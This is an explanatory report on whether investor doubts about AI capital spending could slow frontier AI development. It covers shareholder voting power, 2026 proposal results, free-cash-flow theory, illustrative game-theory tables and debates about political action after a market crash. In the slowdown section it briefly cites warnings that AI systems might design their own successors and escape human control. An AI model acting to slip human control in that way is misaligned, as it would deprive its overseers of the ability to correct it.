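# Investor Doubts About AI Spending and the Case for an AI Slowdown

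## What investors can do about AI spending, and what a pause would mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence spend very large sums on data centres and chips before anyone knows what the resulting models will earn. Some of their shareholders and lenders doubt that the return will be adequate, and they occasionally press for restraint in public, as the investment firm Altimeter Capital did in an open letter to Meta in 2022. Some researchers have also argued for years, on safety grounds, that the world should slow the development of the most capable AI systems, and in 2026 executives at the leading companies began to say something similar.

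If investors made companies spend less, AI might advance more slowly. A company that wanted to pause for safety reasons might also find it easier to justify the pause to shareholders by citing costs rather than dangers. How plausible this is depends partly on what investors can do to a company that ignores them, and partly on what counts as a pause.

### Four financial terms

Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $164.7 billion in cash from its operations in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. It spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. That left $73.3 billion of free cash flow, the operating cash that remains after capex, which a company can pay out, save or use to reduce its debts. Alphabet spent $45.7 billion on buying back its own shares and $10.0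 billion on dividends.

Alphabet's capex had grown by 74% in a year. If it grew by 74% again while cash from operations stayed flat, capex would reach about $159 billion and free cash flow would fall below $6 billion, roughly a tenth of what shareholders received in 2025. This scenario is too pessimistic, since operating cash flow was also growing (by 31% in 2025), but it shows why shareholders watch capex closely. They often learn of it in advance through guidance, a company's public forecast of its results or spending, so a share price can fall months before the company has paid for a new building.

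Dual-class shares give founders more votes per share than other owners. At Alphabet, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries ten, and a Class C share carries none. Insiders hold almost all of the Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of the company's shares and 58.9% of its votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes.

### A spending cut, a slowdown and a pause

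A spending cut is a company's decision to lower its current or planned capex. A slowdown is a lower rate of progress in the capability of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, whether or not anyone intended it. A pause is a deliberate halt to training or developing more capable models, for a period or until some condition is met.

A company can save money on headsets without delaying its language models. At a 2026 shareholder meeting, Meta's management said it expects to reduce the losses of Reality Labs, its division for headsets and AI glasses, after 2026. It also described AI as its highest priority for capital, according to an automated report that Barchart carried.

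Progress could also slow while spending stays high. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that larger training runs might stop producing much better models, or that chip factories and electricity grids might fail to keep up with demand. A developer could also pause training and still have to pay its bills. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. If it paused training, Anthropic could use that capacity to serve customers with existing models.

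Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause needs stated conditions for starting and ending it, and a named party to decide whether they have been met. A budget cut has neither, and ends when money or optimism returns.

### How investors put pressure on a company

An investor who loses faith can sell, but the sale takes no money from the company, because another investor pays for the shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that when Anthropic's stock slid back towards its offer price on its second day of trading, the trades did not change how much the company had raised.

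Investors who sell their shares influence managers by pushing down the share price, which reduces the value of managers' stock awards. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, received $31.3 million for 2025, including $30.2 million in stock awards. A 20% fall in the share price would cut the value of those awards by about $6 million. Other employees hold stock too, and Alphabet's stock-based pay cost it $24.95 billion that year. If the share price falls, a company must give employees more shares to deliver the same pay, or risk losing staff.

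A lower share price also raises the cost of capital, the return that investors and lenders demand for their money. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which works out to about 980 million shares. At a price a quarter lower, it would have needed to sell about 1.3 billion shares, giving up a larger part of the company for the same money. Managers also face a greater risk of being replaced, because an outsider can more easily afford to buy a majority of the votes. Founders who already hold that majority have little to fear, since nobody can make them sell.

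A public letter has no legal force. An activist investor (a shareholder who publicly presses a company to change its strategy, costs or leadership) writes one hoping that other shareholders will sell their shares, vote or at least ask questions. The letter's influence therefore depends largely on how much pressure those actions can put on the company.

Shareholders in the United States elect directors, vote from time to time on executive pay, and vote on proposals that other shareholders submit. Most of those proposals are advisory, so a board may decline to act even on one that passes. American rules also let a company leave a proposal off the ballot if it deals with ordinary business, which probably discourages shareholders from using proposals to set a budget.

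Lawsuits give investors only limited influence over AI spending. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for breaching their duties, but American courts generally defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Under that standard, a claim that directors spent too much on data centres is weak. Shareholders have a better chance when they can show that executives misled them, for instance about costs or expected returns. The threat of such a suit restrains what a company tells investors more than what it spends.

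Investors' most direct option is to refuse to supply new money, because that leaves the company with less to spend. The effect depends on how much the company needs outside funding. Alphabet's cash from operations covered all of its 2025 capex with $73.3 billion left over, so a refusal would have changed little that year. Anthropic is more exposed. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the share offering, and Zinner reported that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. Together, these sums are less than a third of its computing commitments, so future revenue or future investors will have to supply the rest. Besides charging more interest or declining to renew a loan, lenders can write limits on further borrowing into the contract.

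But some investors want the spending to continue. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent on that equipment, and in November 2026 bought about $1 billion of its stock. Google, another supplier, bought about $10 billion and may have to provide $10 billion more under an earlier agreement if certain conditions are met. Because these suppliers earn money when Anthropic expands, they have a reason to keep financing it after a pension fund would have stopped.

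### The 2026 votes at Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes at Meta, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. If he opposed a proposal and every other shareholder voted for it, it would get 39.2% and fail. At Alphabet, a proposal that Larry Page and Sergey Brin opposed could get at most about 47%.

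Alphabet and Meta each put ten shareholder proposals to a vote in 2026, and all twenty failed. The table below combines results from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* and *Meta AGM Results*. The last column shows estimated support without Zuckerberg's votes at Meta and without any Class B votes at Alphabet, assuming all of these votes went against the proposals.

| Company | Subject of the proposal | Support | Estimate without those votes |
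|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Meta | One share, one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta | Publishing results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Meta | Oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Climate commitments | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Meta | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta | Antisemitism and hate on its platforms | 6.6% | 21.3% |
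| Meta | Human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Meta | Child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Meta | Use of H-1B work visas | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Alphabet | One share, one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet | Oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Climate goals and data-centre power | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet | Data privacy governance | 6.0% | 18.5% |
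| Alphabet | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Effects of US immigration policy | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Alphabet | Water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Alphabet | Politicised content moderation | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Alphabet | Viewpoint diversity | 0.2% | 0.5% |

These estimates are rough. For example, the table shows 64.7% support among Meta's independent shareholders for publishing results by share class, while Glass Lewis found only near-majority support. Still, outside shareholders at both companies clearly favor equal voting rights by a large margin. They cannot get them because the proposals are decided under the existing unequal voting rights.

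None of the twenty proposals was about reducing AI spending. Alphabet's AI proposals were for reports or closer board oversight, and several cited the data-centre build-out as a reason for disclosure about water, climate or staff. No proposal at Meta dealt with the size of the AI budget, though shareholders did ask about the level of investment in its Reality Labs division. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told the meeting that the company had bought back no shares for two quarters, and Zuckerberg said that it does not manage the business to a target profit margin.

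Founder control explains why the proposals on voting rights failed, but even the most popular AI proposal would have lost without the founders' votes, with under 38% support. Amazon has no dual-class structure, and its best-supported AI proposal, for a report on how data centres affect its emissions targets, got 18.4%. Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. These figures are little evidence of whether shareholders like the spending, because nobody put that to a vote. They do suggest that most shareholders leave AI policy to the board when they have the choice.

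A shareholder proposal can have some effect without passing. One shareholder proposed that Alphabet write AI oversight into its audit committee's charter. Alphabet had set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and its board cited that committee as a reason to vote against the proposal. It is hard to tell from the timing alone whether shareholder pressure led Alphabet to create the committee.

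### Which frontier developers have public shareholders

Alphabet and Meta have traded on the stock market for years. SpaceX owns the developer xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. It raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest share offering in history.

Buying Anthropic's stock gives investors little power over the company. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public shares carry one vote each, but the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A separate trust elects most of the board, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term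 Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to keep its trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Two people familiar with the plan had told reporters that the founders' extra votes would help insulate them from "outside shareholder pressure", according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders to make Anthropic spend less or to prevent a pause.

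OpenAI, which is still private, announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a share offering, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It originally aimed to list in the second half of the year. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, citing the New York Times, reports that it then leaned towards waiting until 2027. Its advisers had pointed to volatile technology shares and the weak performance of SpaceX's stock. In this case, market doubt did affect a frontier developer's plans to sell new shares. But a delayed listing need not lead to a spending cut, because OpenAI can keep raising money privately, and Anthropic's record share sale a few months later showed that public investors had plenty of money for AI.

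### The 2026 debate about slowing down

Anthropic made its call on 4 June 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", mainly because AI systems might soon design their own successors and people might lose control of them. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or stop if other developers near the frontier did so too and each could verify that the others had. Some press coverage, including Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), described this conditional position as urging a pause. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They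 did not ask for a slowdown to begin at once. The petition had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories.

The signatories also held that no laboratory can slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each party does better by defecting, although all would gain from cooperating. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since OpenAI briefly paused its own model training after a security incident in July, and Favaro and Clark accept that one laboratory could stop immediately. They object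 that a lone pause "accomplishes much less", since it would mostly change who is in front. The commercial cost to that laboratory may also be severe. In Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic told prospective investors that it would pace its work only together with the rest of the industry, and would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research.

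## The case that investor doubt could help slow AI

Investors might slow all AI companies at once, even if no company can slow down alone. Companies would not have to trust their rivals' promises, and nobody would have to agree on how dangerous AI is. Parts of this case come from a 1986 corporate finance paper and from forum debates in 2024 and 2025. The paper predates the AI boom, and the forum posts contain no formal analysis of the race between companies, so the application of the theory to data centres and the two-company game below are reconstructions.

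### Spare cash and outside money

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers tend to expand their companies beyond the size that serves shareholders best. Growth gives them more resources to control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and expansion creates senior posts for rewarding middle managers. The temptation is greatest in a company with a lot of free cash flow, which Jensen defined as the cash left after funding every project worth more than it costs, with future income discounted at the cost of capital. Managers can spend this cash without persuading anyone outside the company. If they had to sell shares or bonds first, investors could examine the plan and refuse to fund it, or charge more.

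Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. Consumption had fallen and the industry had too much capacity, but managers kept exploring. By one estimate Jensen cites, what they found was worth at most 90 cents for each dollar spent, and sometimes under 60. Shareholders seem to have noticed, because between 1975 and 1981 an oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced more exploration, while other industrial companies' shares tended to rise on news of more investment. Takeover bids, or the fear of them, ended much of this spending. Phillips and Unocal, both under threat, bought back large parts of their own stock and cut capital spending sharply, and Arco did the same voluntarily.

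Alphabet's managers were in a similar position in 2025, with cash left over after capex and no hostile bidder to fear. By late 2026 the spare cash was disappearing. Analysts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to spend $5.8 trillion on capex between 2026 and 2030, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on S&P Global Market Intelligence research. They expected capex to use up all of the five companies' combined operating cash flow for fiscal 2026 to 2028. After the October results, analysts raised their capex forecasts for those three years by $189 billion and their cash flow forecasts by only $102 billion.

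Outside investors have to supply the difference. The subtitle of *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), by a bond investor at the fund manager Invesco, suggests that credit may determine the pace of the technology. According to Jensen's theory, investors regain some control when companies need outside money, even over founders they cannot outvote.

But the theory predicts only that outside investors will stop projects they expect to lose money. A company that spends all its operating cash on data centres has no free cash flow in the accounting sense, but it may still have tens of billions in Jensen's sense if the data centres will earn less than the cost of capital. Jensen also made an exception for fast-growing companies with very profitable projects and no spare cash. They already raise money from the markets regularly, so extra debt adds little discipline. Anthropic fits that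 description if its new shareholders are right about its prospects.

### Progress that depends on growing investment

A sudden loss of funding would matter more for AI than for most technologies if AI progress needs ever larger investment. In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, Benjamin Todd (2024) estimated from option prices that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. Todd expected a crash to delay very capable AI modestly, perhaps by a couple of years if AI stocks halved, partly because start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money.

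One reader replied that the effect could be much larger. The reader argued that AI progress comes from exponential growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which both depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A crash would break those trends. By contrast, the reader said, a shortage of money would have done the iPhone little harm, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

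Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but doubted that a stock market crash would necessarily cause one, because the big cloud companies' revenues do not depend much on the economic cycle. Todd added that this argument had been more plausible when the essay first appeared, since debt now paid for more of the spending. The other objection was that a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, because past investment has already fixed much of the next few years' growth in computing power, and new advances could bring investors back before then. The reader conceded part of the argument, and no longer thought it likely that falling investment and weaker models would reinforce each other.

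What survives is a claim about long slumps. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give it a mathematical form. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and companies improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. If training and experiments keep a constant share of all research compute, the model settles into a simple rule:

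growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here ε is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ/β is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. If both stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen, and the horizon would grow about threefold over two years instead of elevenfold.

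As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, though they do not treat this as decisive because it covers only two families. They also applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On that basis, agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

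The model helps the case for investor pressure because it implies that slower growth in spending would be enough to slow AI, even without cuts. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were on course to spend more than $720 billion on capex in 2026, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, or growth of roughly 70% a year. A Goldman Sachs projection in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) has AI capex rising from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but they suggest that spending growth will drop sharply even without a crash, and investor doubt could make that happen sooner.

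The weak point is the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without more chips. Anthropic has warned of something close to this, that AI may soon design its own successors. If that happens, the rule would no longer hold just when a slowdown would matter most.

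Investors could also change what companies do with the money they have. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was written when investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. It interprets the gap as a bet on consumer brands, since the two companies should have been worth similar amounts if investors had been pricing in superintelligence. In a bear market, the post argues, these investors would demand profits. Because "building a superhuman AI researcher is not a profitable activity", the companies would move staff and computing power from research into products such as customer service agents.

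One commenter objected that OpenAI's investors had little will to restrain Sam Altman, who had defeated the board's attempt to remove him. The commenter also could not see how OpenAI might raise revenue beyond what it was already doing, so the main way to improve profits would be to cut research spending. That last point supports the author's case, because a slowdown would have to reduce research.

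The distinction between products and research looks less secure, because a company can sell a good coding model and also use it to develop the next one. A demand for profit therefore need not stop it from competing to build more advanced AI. Investors have also been more patient so far than the post predicted. The post called the finances in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, somewhat unrealistic, including data-centre investment of half a trillion dollars a year, but four companies' capital spending alone passed that amount in 2026.

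### A shock that reaches every rival

If AI shares fell across the market, the cost of capital would rise for every listed developer in the same week. That could change what each developer wants to do, regardless of what the others do.

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to expand, at a cost of $100 billion today, or to hold. The results come in five years. If only one expands, it earns an extra $180 billion and its rival loses $70 billion as customers leave. If both expand, each earns an extra $110 billion. If both hold, nothing changes. The table shows each company's net gain in today's money, in billions of dollars. All the inputs are illustrative.

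| Choices | Capital costs 8% a year | Capital costs 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| A expands, B holds | A: +23, B: −48 | A: −11, B: −35 |
| A holds, B expands | A: −48, B: +23 | A: −35, B: −11 |
| Both expand | A: −25, B: −25 | A: −45, B: −45 |

At a discount rate of 8%, company A does better by expanding, whatever B does. If B holds, A gains $23 billion instead of nothing, and if B expands, A loses $25 billion instead of $48 billion. B faces the same choice, so both expand and lose $25 billion each, though both would have been better off holding. At 15%, each company does better by holding, whatever the other does, so neither has to inspect the other's data centres or believe its promises. Holding becomes the better choice above about 12.5%, the rate at which $180 billion in five years is worth $100 billion now.

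This fails if one company needs no outside money. If B can pay from its own cash and its founders still judge projects at 8%, B still expands. A now pays 15%, so it would rather hold and lose 35 than expand and lose 45. The shock has turned B's loss of 25 into a gain of 23, and the most capable model may arrive about as soon as before. B's cash has a cost too, because B could return it to shareholders, who now want 15%. B's founders would be ignoring that cost, as Jensen accused the oil companies of doing.

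Readers of *Finance and AI Timelines* suggested several candidates for B. One pointed out that Google had reached the front of the AI race while running a profitable business, and expected frontier AI to survive a bear market inside the technology giants. The commenter also thought the United States and China would both use state money if private funds ran out. The 2026 cash flow forecasts weaken the first suggestion, because even the giants now seem likely to need lenders, but they don't affect the second.

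The size of the payoff also matters. If expanding were worth $1 trillion in five years instead of $180 billion, the cost of capital would have to exceed 58% before holding became the better choice. Executives who expect AI to transform the economy probably put the payoff closer to $1 trillion.

More expensive capital may also lead companies to give less weight to a future catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if the risk is low enough, but at higher risk they can sustain a shared, slower pace out of self-interest. A higher discount rate makes that slower pace harder to sustain if the danger grows with the gap between capability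 and safety, because the worst risks of a long race lie in the future and count for less. The model has no direct cost of development, so it leaves out the saving that drives the table above. For a company already spending all its cash, that saving is immediate and is likely to be the stronger effect, but a developer restrained mainly by fear of disaster could respond to more expensive capital by speeding up.

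### Political influence after a crash

Some people who want AI to slow down have thought about how to use a crash. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on Todd's essay, suggested that anyone pessimistic enough about controlling AI might "optimize for a situation where we get a crash" and hold investments that do well when AI stocks fall.

The most sustained version of the political argument comes from Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner against frontier AI development who posts as Remmelt on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Remmelt, 2024) describes a brief period in which investment has dropped, the public has turned against AI, and politicians have stopped listening to the companies' lobbyists. A commenter called huw proposed using that period to secure controls on large models and international treaties. Remmelt favoured premarket approval,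 under which developers would design a model for stated uses and independent auditors would check its safety tests before release. By October 2024 Remmelt was calling a crash "our best bet for restricting AI" in the title of a post.

Rules passed in such a window could outlast it. A licensing law would stay in force after investment returned, until somebody repealed it, so even a short crash could produce a long slowdown. This part of the case comes closest to a real pause, because legislators can specify who decides when development may resume.

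Leicht is unsympathetic to this argument, but *Bubble Politics* supports some of it. Leicht expects a crash to make populist crackdowns more attractive and to give arguments to groups that had lost earlier fights over AI policy, namely environmentalists, copyright holders, organised labour and critics of large technology companies. But Leicht also expects core AI research to survive, because most of the computing power for the next few years is already paid for or promised, and thinks proposals aimed at catastrophic risks would lose credibility. Todd gave safety groups a similar warning. The coalition that gains power after a crash may therefore want rules on copyright or data centres, which would slow frontier AI only indirectly.

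Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, accepted that talk of powerful AI would not persuade people during a crash, and proposed a movement built around groups with other grievances. Several readers doubted that the opportunity to slow AI would come. Knight Lee expected larger companies to buy any AI developer that failed, and people to keep using its products. Karthik Tadepalli, replying to Remmelt on the EA Forum, expected the US government to prop up the companies, partly because of competition with China.

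Vladimir Nesov objected that a crash would leave a glut of cheap computing power, because AI companies can cut training and research at short notice but data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. Remmelt conceded that a crash alone would not be enough, and worried that researchers freed from pressure to release products might use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of model.

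Remmelt's forecasts of a crash have also been unstable. In August 2024 Remmelt put the chance of a large, sustained fall in AI investment and share prices within five years at 80%. The estimate rose to 90%, fell to 40% in February 2025 as technology executives gained influence in Washington, and rose again to 70% by mid-March. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from a trader named Marcus that the market would crash by the end of 2026, with the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia as the test. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had earned too much for Remmelt to win, and Marcus asked for payment. That result is only weak evidence about the longer forecast, which runs to August 2029, because Remmelt had thought all along that investment could collapse while customers kept paying.

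### What the case depends on

The argument for a slowdown rests on these factual claims, and the argument for a political window adds the last:

- Investors or lenders can make companies spend less on AI, even where founders hold most of the votes.
- AI revenue stays too low to pay for the planned data centres.
- The leading developers all lose access to cheap money at about the same time, and no government, parent company or supplier makes up the shortfall.
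- Companies respond by cutting the computing power they use for research and training, and not only dividends, headsets or unrelated staff.
- Better algorithms cannot make up for the missing chips.
- The shortage of money outlasts the growth in computing power that earlier investment has already paid for.
- Legislators pass binding rules on frontier AI before the money comes back.

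## The case that investors want cheaper AI rather than slower AI

An investor who objects to the price of a data centre may not object to the models that run in it. If most doubtful investors are like this, they want AI to earn more or cost less, and they would resist a pause that delayed earnings. Lower spending might still slow AI, but a company could also satisfy these investors by cutting staff or training models more cheaply.

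### What activist investors have asked for

Activist investors who raised AI in early 2026 mostly wanted companies to adopt it faster or explain it better. *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*, a review by Dixon, Ryan and colleagues on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three campaigns. In one, Starboard Value told the travel site TripAdvisor in February that it was deploying AI too slowly. In another, Elliott Management urged London Stock Exchange Group, which runs the exchange and sells financial data, to explain its AI strategy more clearly. Elliott seemed to think that other investors were exaggerating the threat AI posed to the company's business.

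In March, Irenic Capital Management wrote to Snap, the owner of Snapchat, that "AI can and should replace many existing roles". A month later, Snap announced plans to lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. The timing suggests that Irenic had some influence, although Snap may already have been planning the cuts.

Dixon and colleagues find two common complaints, that companies adopt AI too slowly and that they describe its benefits too vaguely. Their firm, Edelman Smithfield, advises companies on communicating with investors, so it has a commercial reason to present vague messaging as dangerous. But the bank Morgan Stanley reached a similar conclusion. *Does Your AI Strategy (or Lack Thereof) Invite Activism?* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports the bank's finding that activists usually want companies to use AI more aggressively, to cut costs or enter new markets.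 Axios' *Activist urges New York Times to further embrace AI* (2025) describes an earlier example, in which the investment firm Fivespan Partners bought a stake in the newspaper and argued that AI could help it gain subscribers.

Campaigns like these probably speed up frontier AI slightly. If Snap replaces employees with AI, some of the savings on wages may go to the companies that run the models, which makes their data centres easier to finance. But none of these targets is a frontier developer, so the campaigns are only indirect evidence of what investors want from Alphabet or Amazon. An older campaign, in which an Alphabet investor criticised one of its AI businesses for its cost, is more direct evidence. In November 2022 TCI Fund Management, which held a $6 billion stake in Alphabet, asked it to employ fewer people and reduce the losses of its self-driving unit Waymo, according to Reuters'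 *Investor TCI urges Alphabet to cut excessive headcount, costs* (2022).

No activist investor seems to have campaigned publicly in 2025 or 2026 for a large company to cut its capital spending on AI, though some may have done so privately. Alpha Wealth Funds opposed Alphabet's spending in a quarterly fund letter, according to Insider Monkey's *The Fund Mounts Against Alphabet’s (GOOG) Aggressive AI Spending*, but managers write such letters mainly for their clients.

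SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, came closest to running a campaign. On 30 November 2026 it announced shareholder proposals, listed on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, that ask Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report what their AI investments earn. SOC Investment Group (2026) also asks Amazon how much future revenue it would need to match its returns of the past ten years, and argues that shareholders are "flying blind" without these figures. It points out that Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capex in 2026, and that its free cash flow was −$42 billion over the twelve months to September.

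A disappointing report could lead to calls for a spending cut, while a good one would make the spending easier to defend, so SOC's request is compatible with either outcome.

### Ackman's argument for applauding AI capex

Bill Ackman, who runs the hedge fund manager Pershing Square, argues that shareholders should welcome much of this spending. In a letter in Pershing Square Holdings' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), he writes that shareholders who trust a company's managers "should be applauding rather than booing" if the company announces a large increase in capex because demand has risen. Booing is appropriate if the company has discovered that it must spend more than expected on maintaining its existing business. Spending on growth makes a company more valuable if the expected return is comfortably above the cost of capital and the company can afford it.

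Ackman thought Alphabet, Amazon and Meta met these conditions. They had allocated capital well in the past, and they told investors they were responding to a surge in demand or had profitable uses of their own for the computing power. Their share prices had fallen anyway, which Ackman blamed on short-term investors using borrowed money. These investors have more influence on prices because index funds rarely sell, and a small loss can force them to sell. If he is right, a price fall after a capex announcement is weak evidence of what long-term shareholders want.

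金融界's *Bill Ackman深度拆解AI投资* (2026) summarises a November letter in which Ackman estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre would cost $40–50 billion to build and bring in $15–20 billion a year, half of it operating profit. The pre-tax return would be between 15% ($7.5 billion on $50 billion) and 25% ($10 billion on $40 billion). The building, power supply and cooling can last 30 years or more, so a company does not have to rebuild everything when it replaces the servers after five or six years. Ackman thinks investors mistake much of this growth spending for maintenance and underestimate the revenue that should follow a year or two later.

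The estimate is sensitive to revenue. If revenue were $11.25 billion, a quarter below the bottom of the range, and costs stayed at $7.5 billion, the return on a $50 billion site would fall from 15% to 7.5%. The distinction between growth and maintenance also becomes less helpful as companies build more data centres. If $30 billion of a site's cost were servers that lasted six years, replacing them would cost $5 billion a year. A company with 20 such sites would spend $100 billion a year just to keep its capacity.

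Ackman also had money at stake. Pershing Square already owned shares in Alphabet and Amazon, and it bought shares in Meta after an unexpectedly high spending forecast cut Meta's share price by 20%. Meta made up 10% of the fund's capital at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bill Ackman takes stake in Meta, flags significant upside potential from AI*. Ackman wrote in February that all three companies could comfortably afford their plans. Amazon's negative cash flow has since made that claim harder to defend.

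Even Ackman's support depends on returns. He expects Meta could cut costs again, as it did in its 2023 "Year of Efficiency", if revenue growth slowed or AI earned less than hoped. A shareholder who thinks this way would accept less spending for financial reasons, but would have no reason to support a pause while the spending was profitable.

### Why a diversified shareholder may oppose an industry-wide pause

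Many shareholders own the whole industry through index funds, so they receive part of what each company pays the others. When Amazon buys a chip, its free cash flow falls, but the chip designer's profit rises. An investor who held only Amazon would see the purchase purely as a cost. Similarly, when an AI developer rents computing power from Google, Google's cloud division gains. Pershing Square Holdings put that division's revenue at $70 billion a year, growing by 48%, with a 24% profit margin in 2025.

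The earlier example of companies A and B shows how much this can matter. Each could spend $100 billion on expansion, and at an 8% cost of capital, each lost $25 billion if both expanded. Suppose one investor owns all of A, B and their suppliers, and 40% of what A and B spend becomes profit for the suppliers. The table shows the gains in billions of dollars. As before, the inputs are illustrative.

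| Choices | A and B together | Suppliers | Owner of all the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A expands | −25 | +40 | +15 |
| Both expand | −50 | +80 | +30 |

An investor who owned only A and B would want neither to expand. An investor who owned all the companies would want both to expand if the suppliers kept more than about 25% of the spending. At a 15% cost of capital, A and B would together lose $90 billion, and that threshold would rise to about 45%.

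This owner could still want a particular company to spend less. Suppose a third company, C, spent $100 billion on a project worth $40 billion in today's money. C would lose $60 billion and the suppliers would gain $40 billion, leaving the owner $20 billion worse off. The owner would want C to stop while A and B continued, but an industry-wide pause would stop all three.

A pause would also lower the value of shares whose prices already include years of expected growth. According to Pershing Square Holdings, the ten largest companies make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500. Analysts expected their earnings per share to grow by more than 20% a year for two years, nearly three times the rate for the other 490. Ackman attributes their strength partly to their leadership in AI. If these ten companies lost 30% of their value, an S&P 500 index fund would lose about 12%, even if no other share fell.

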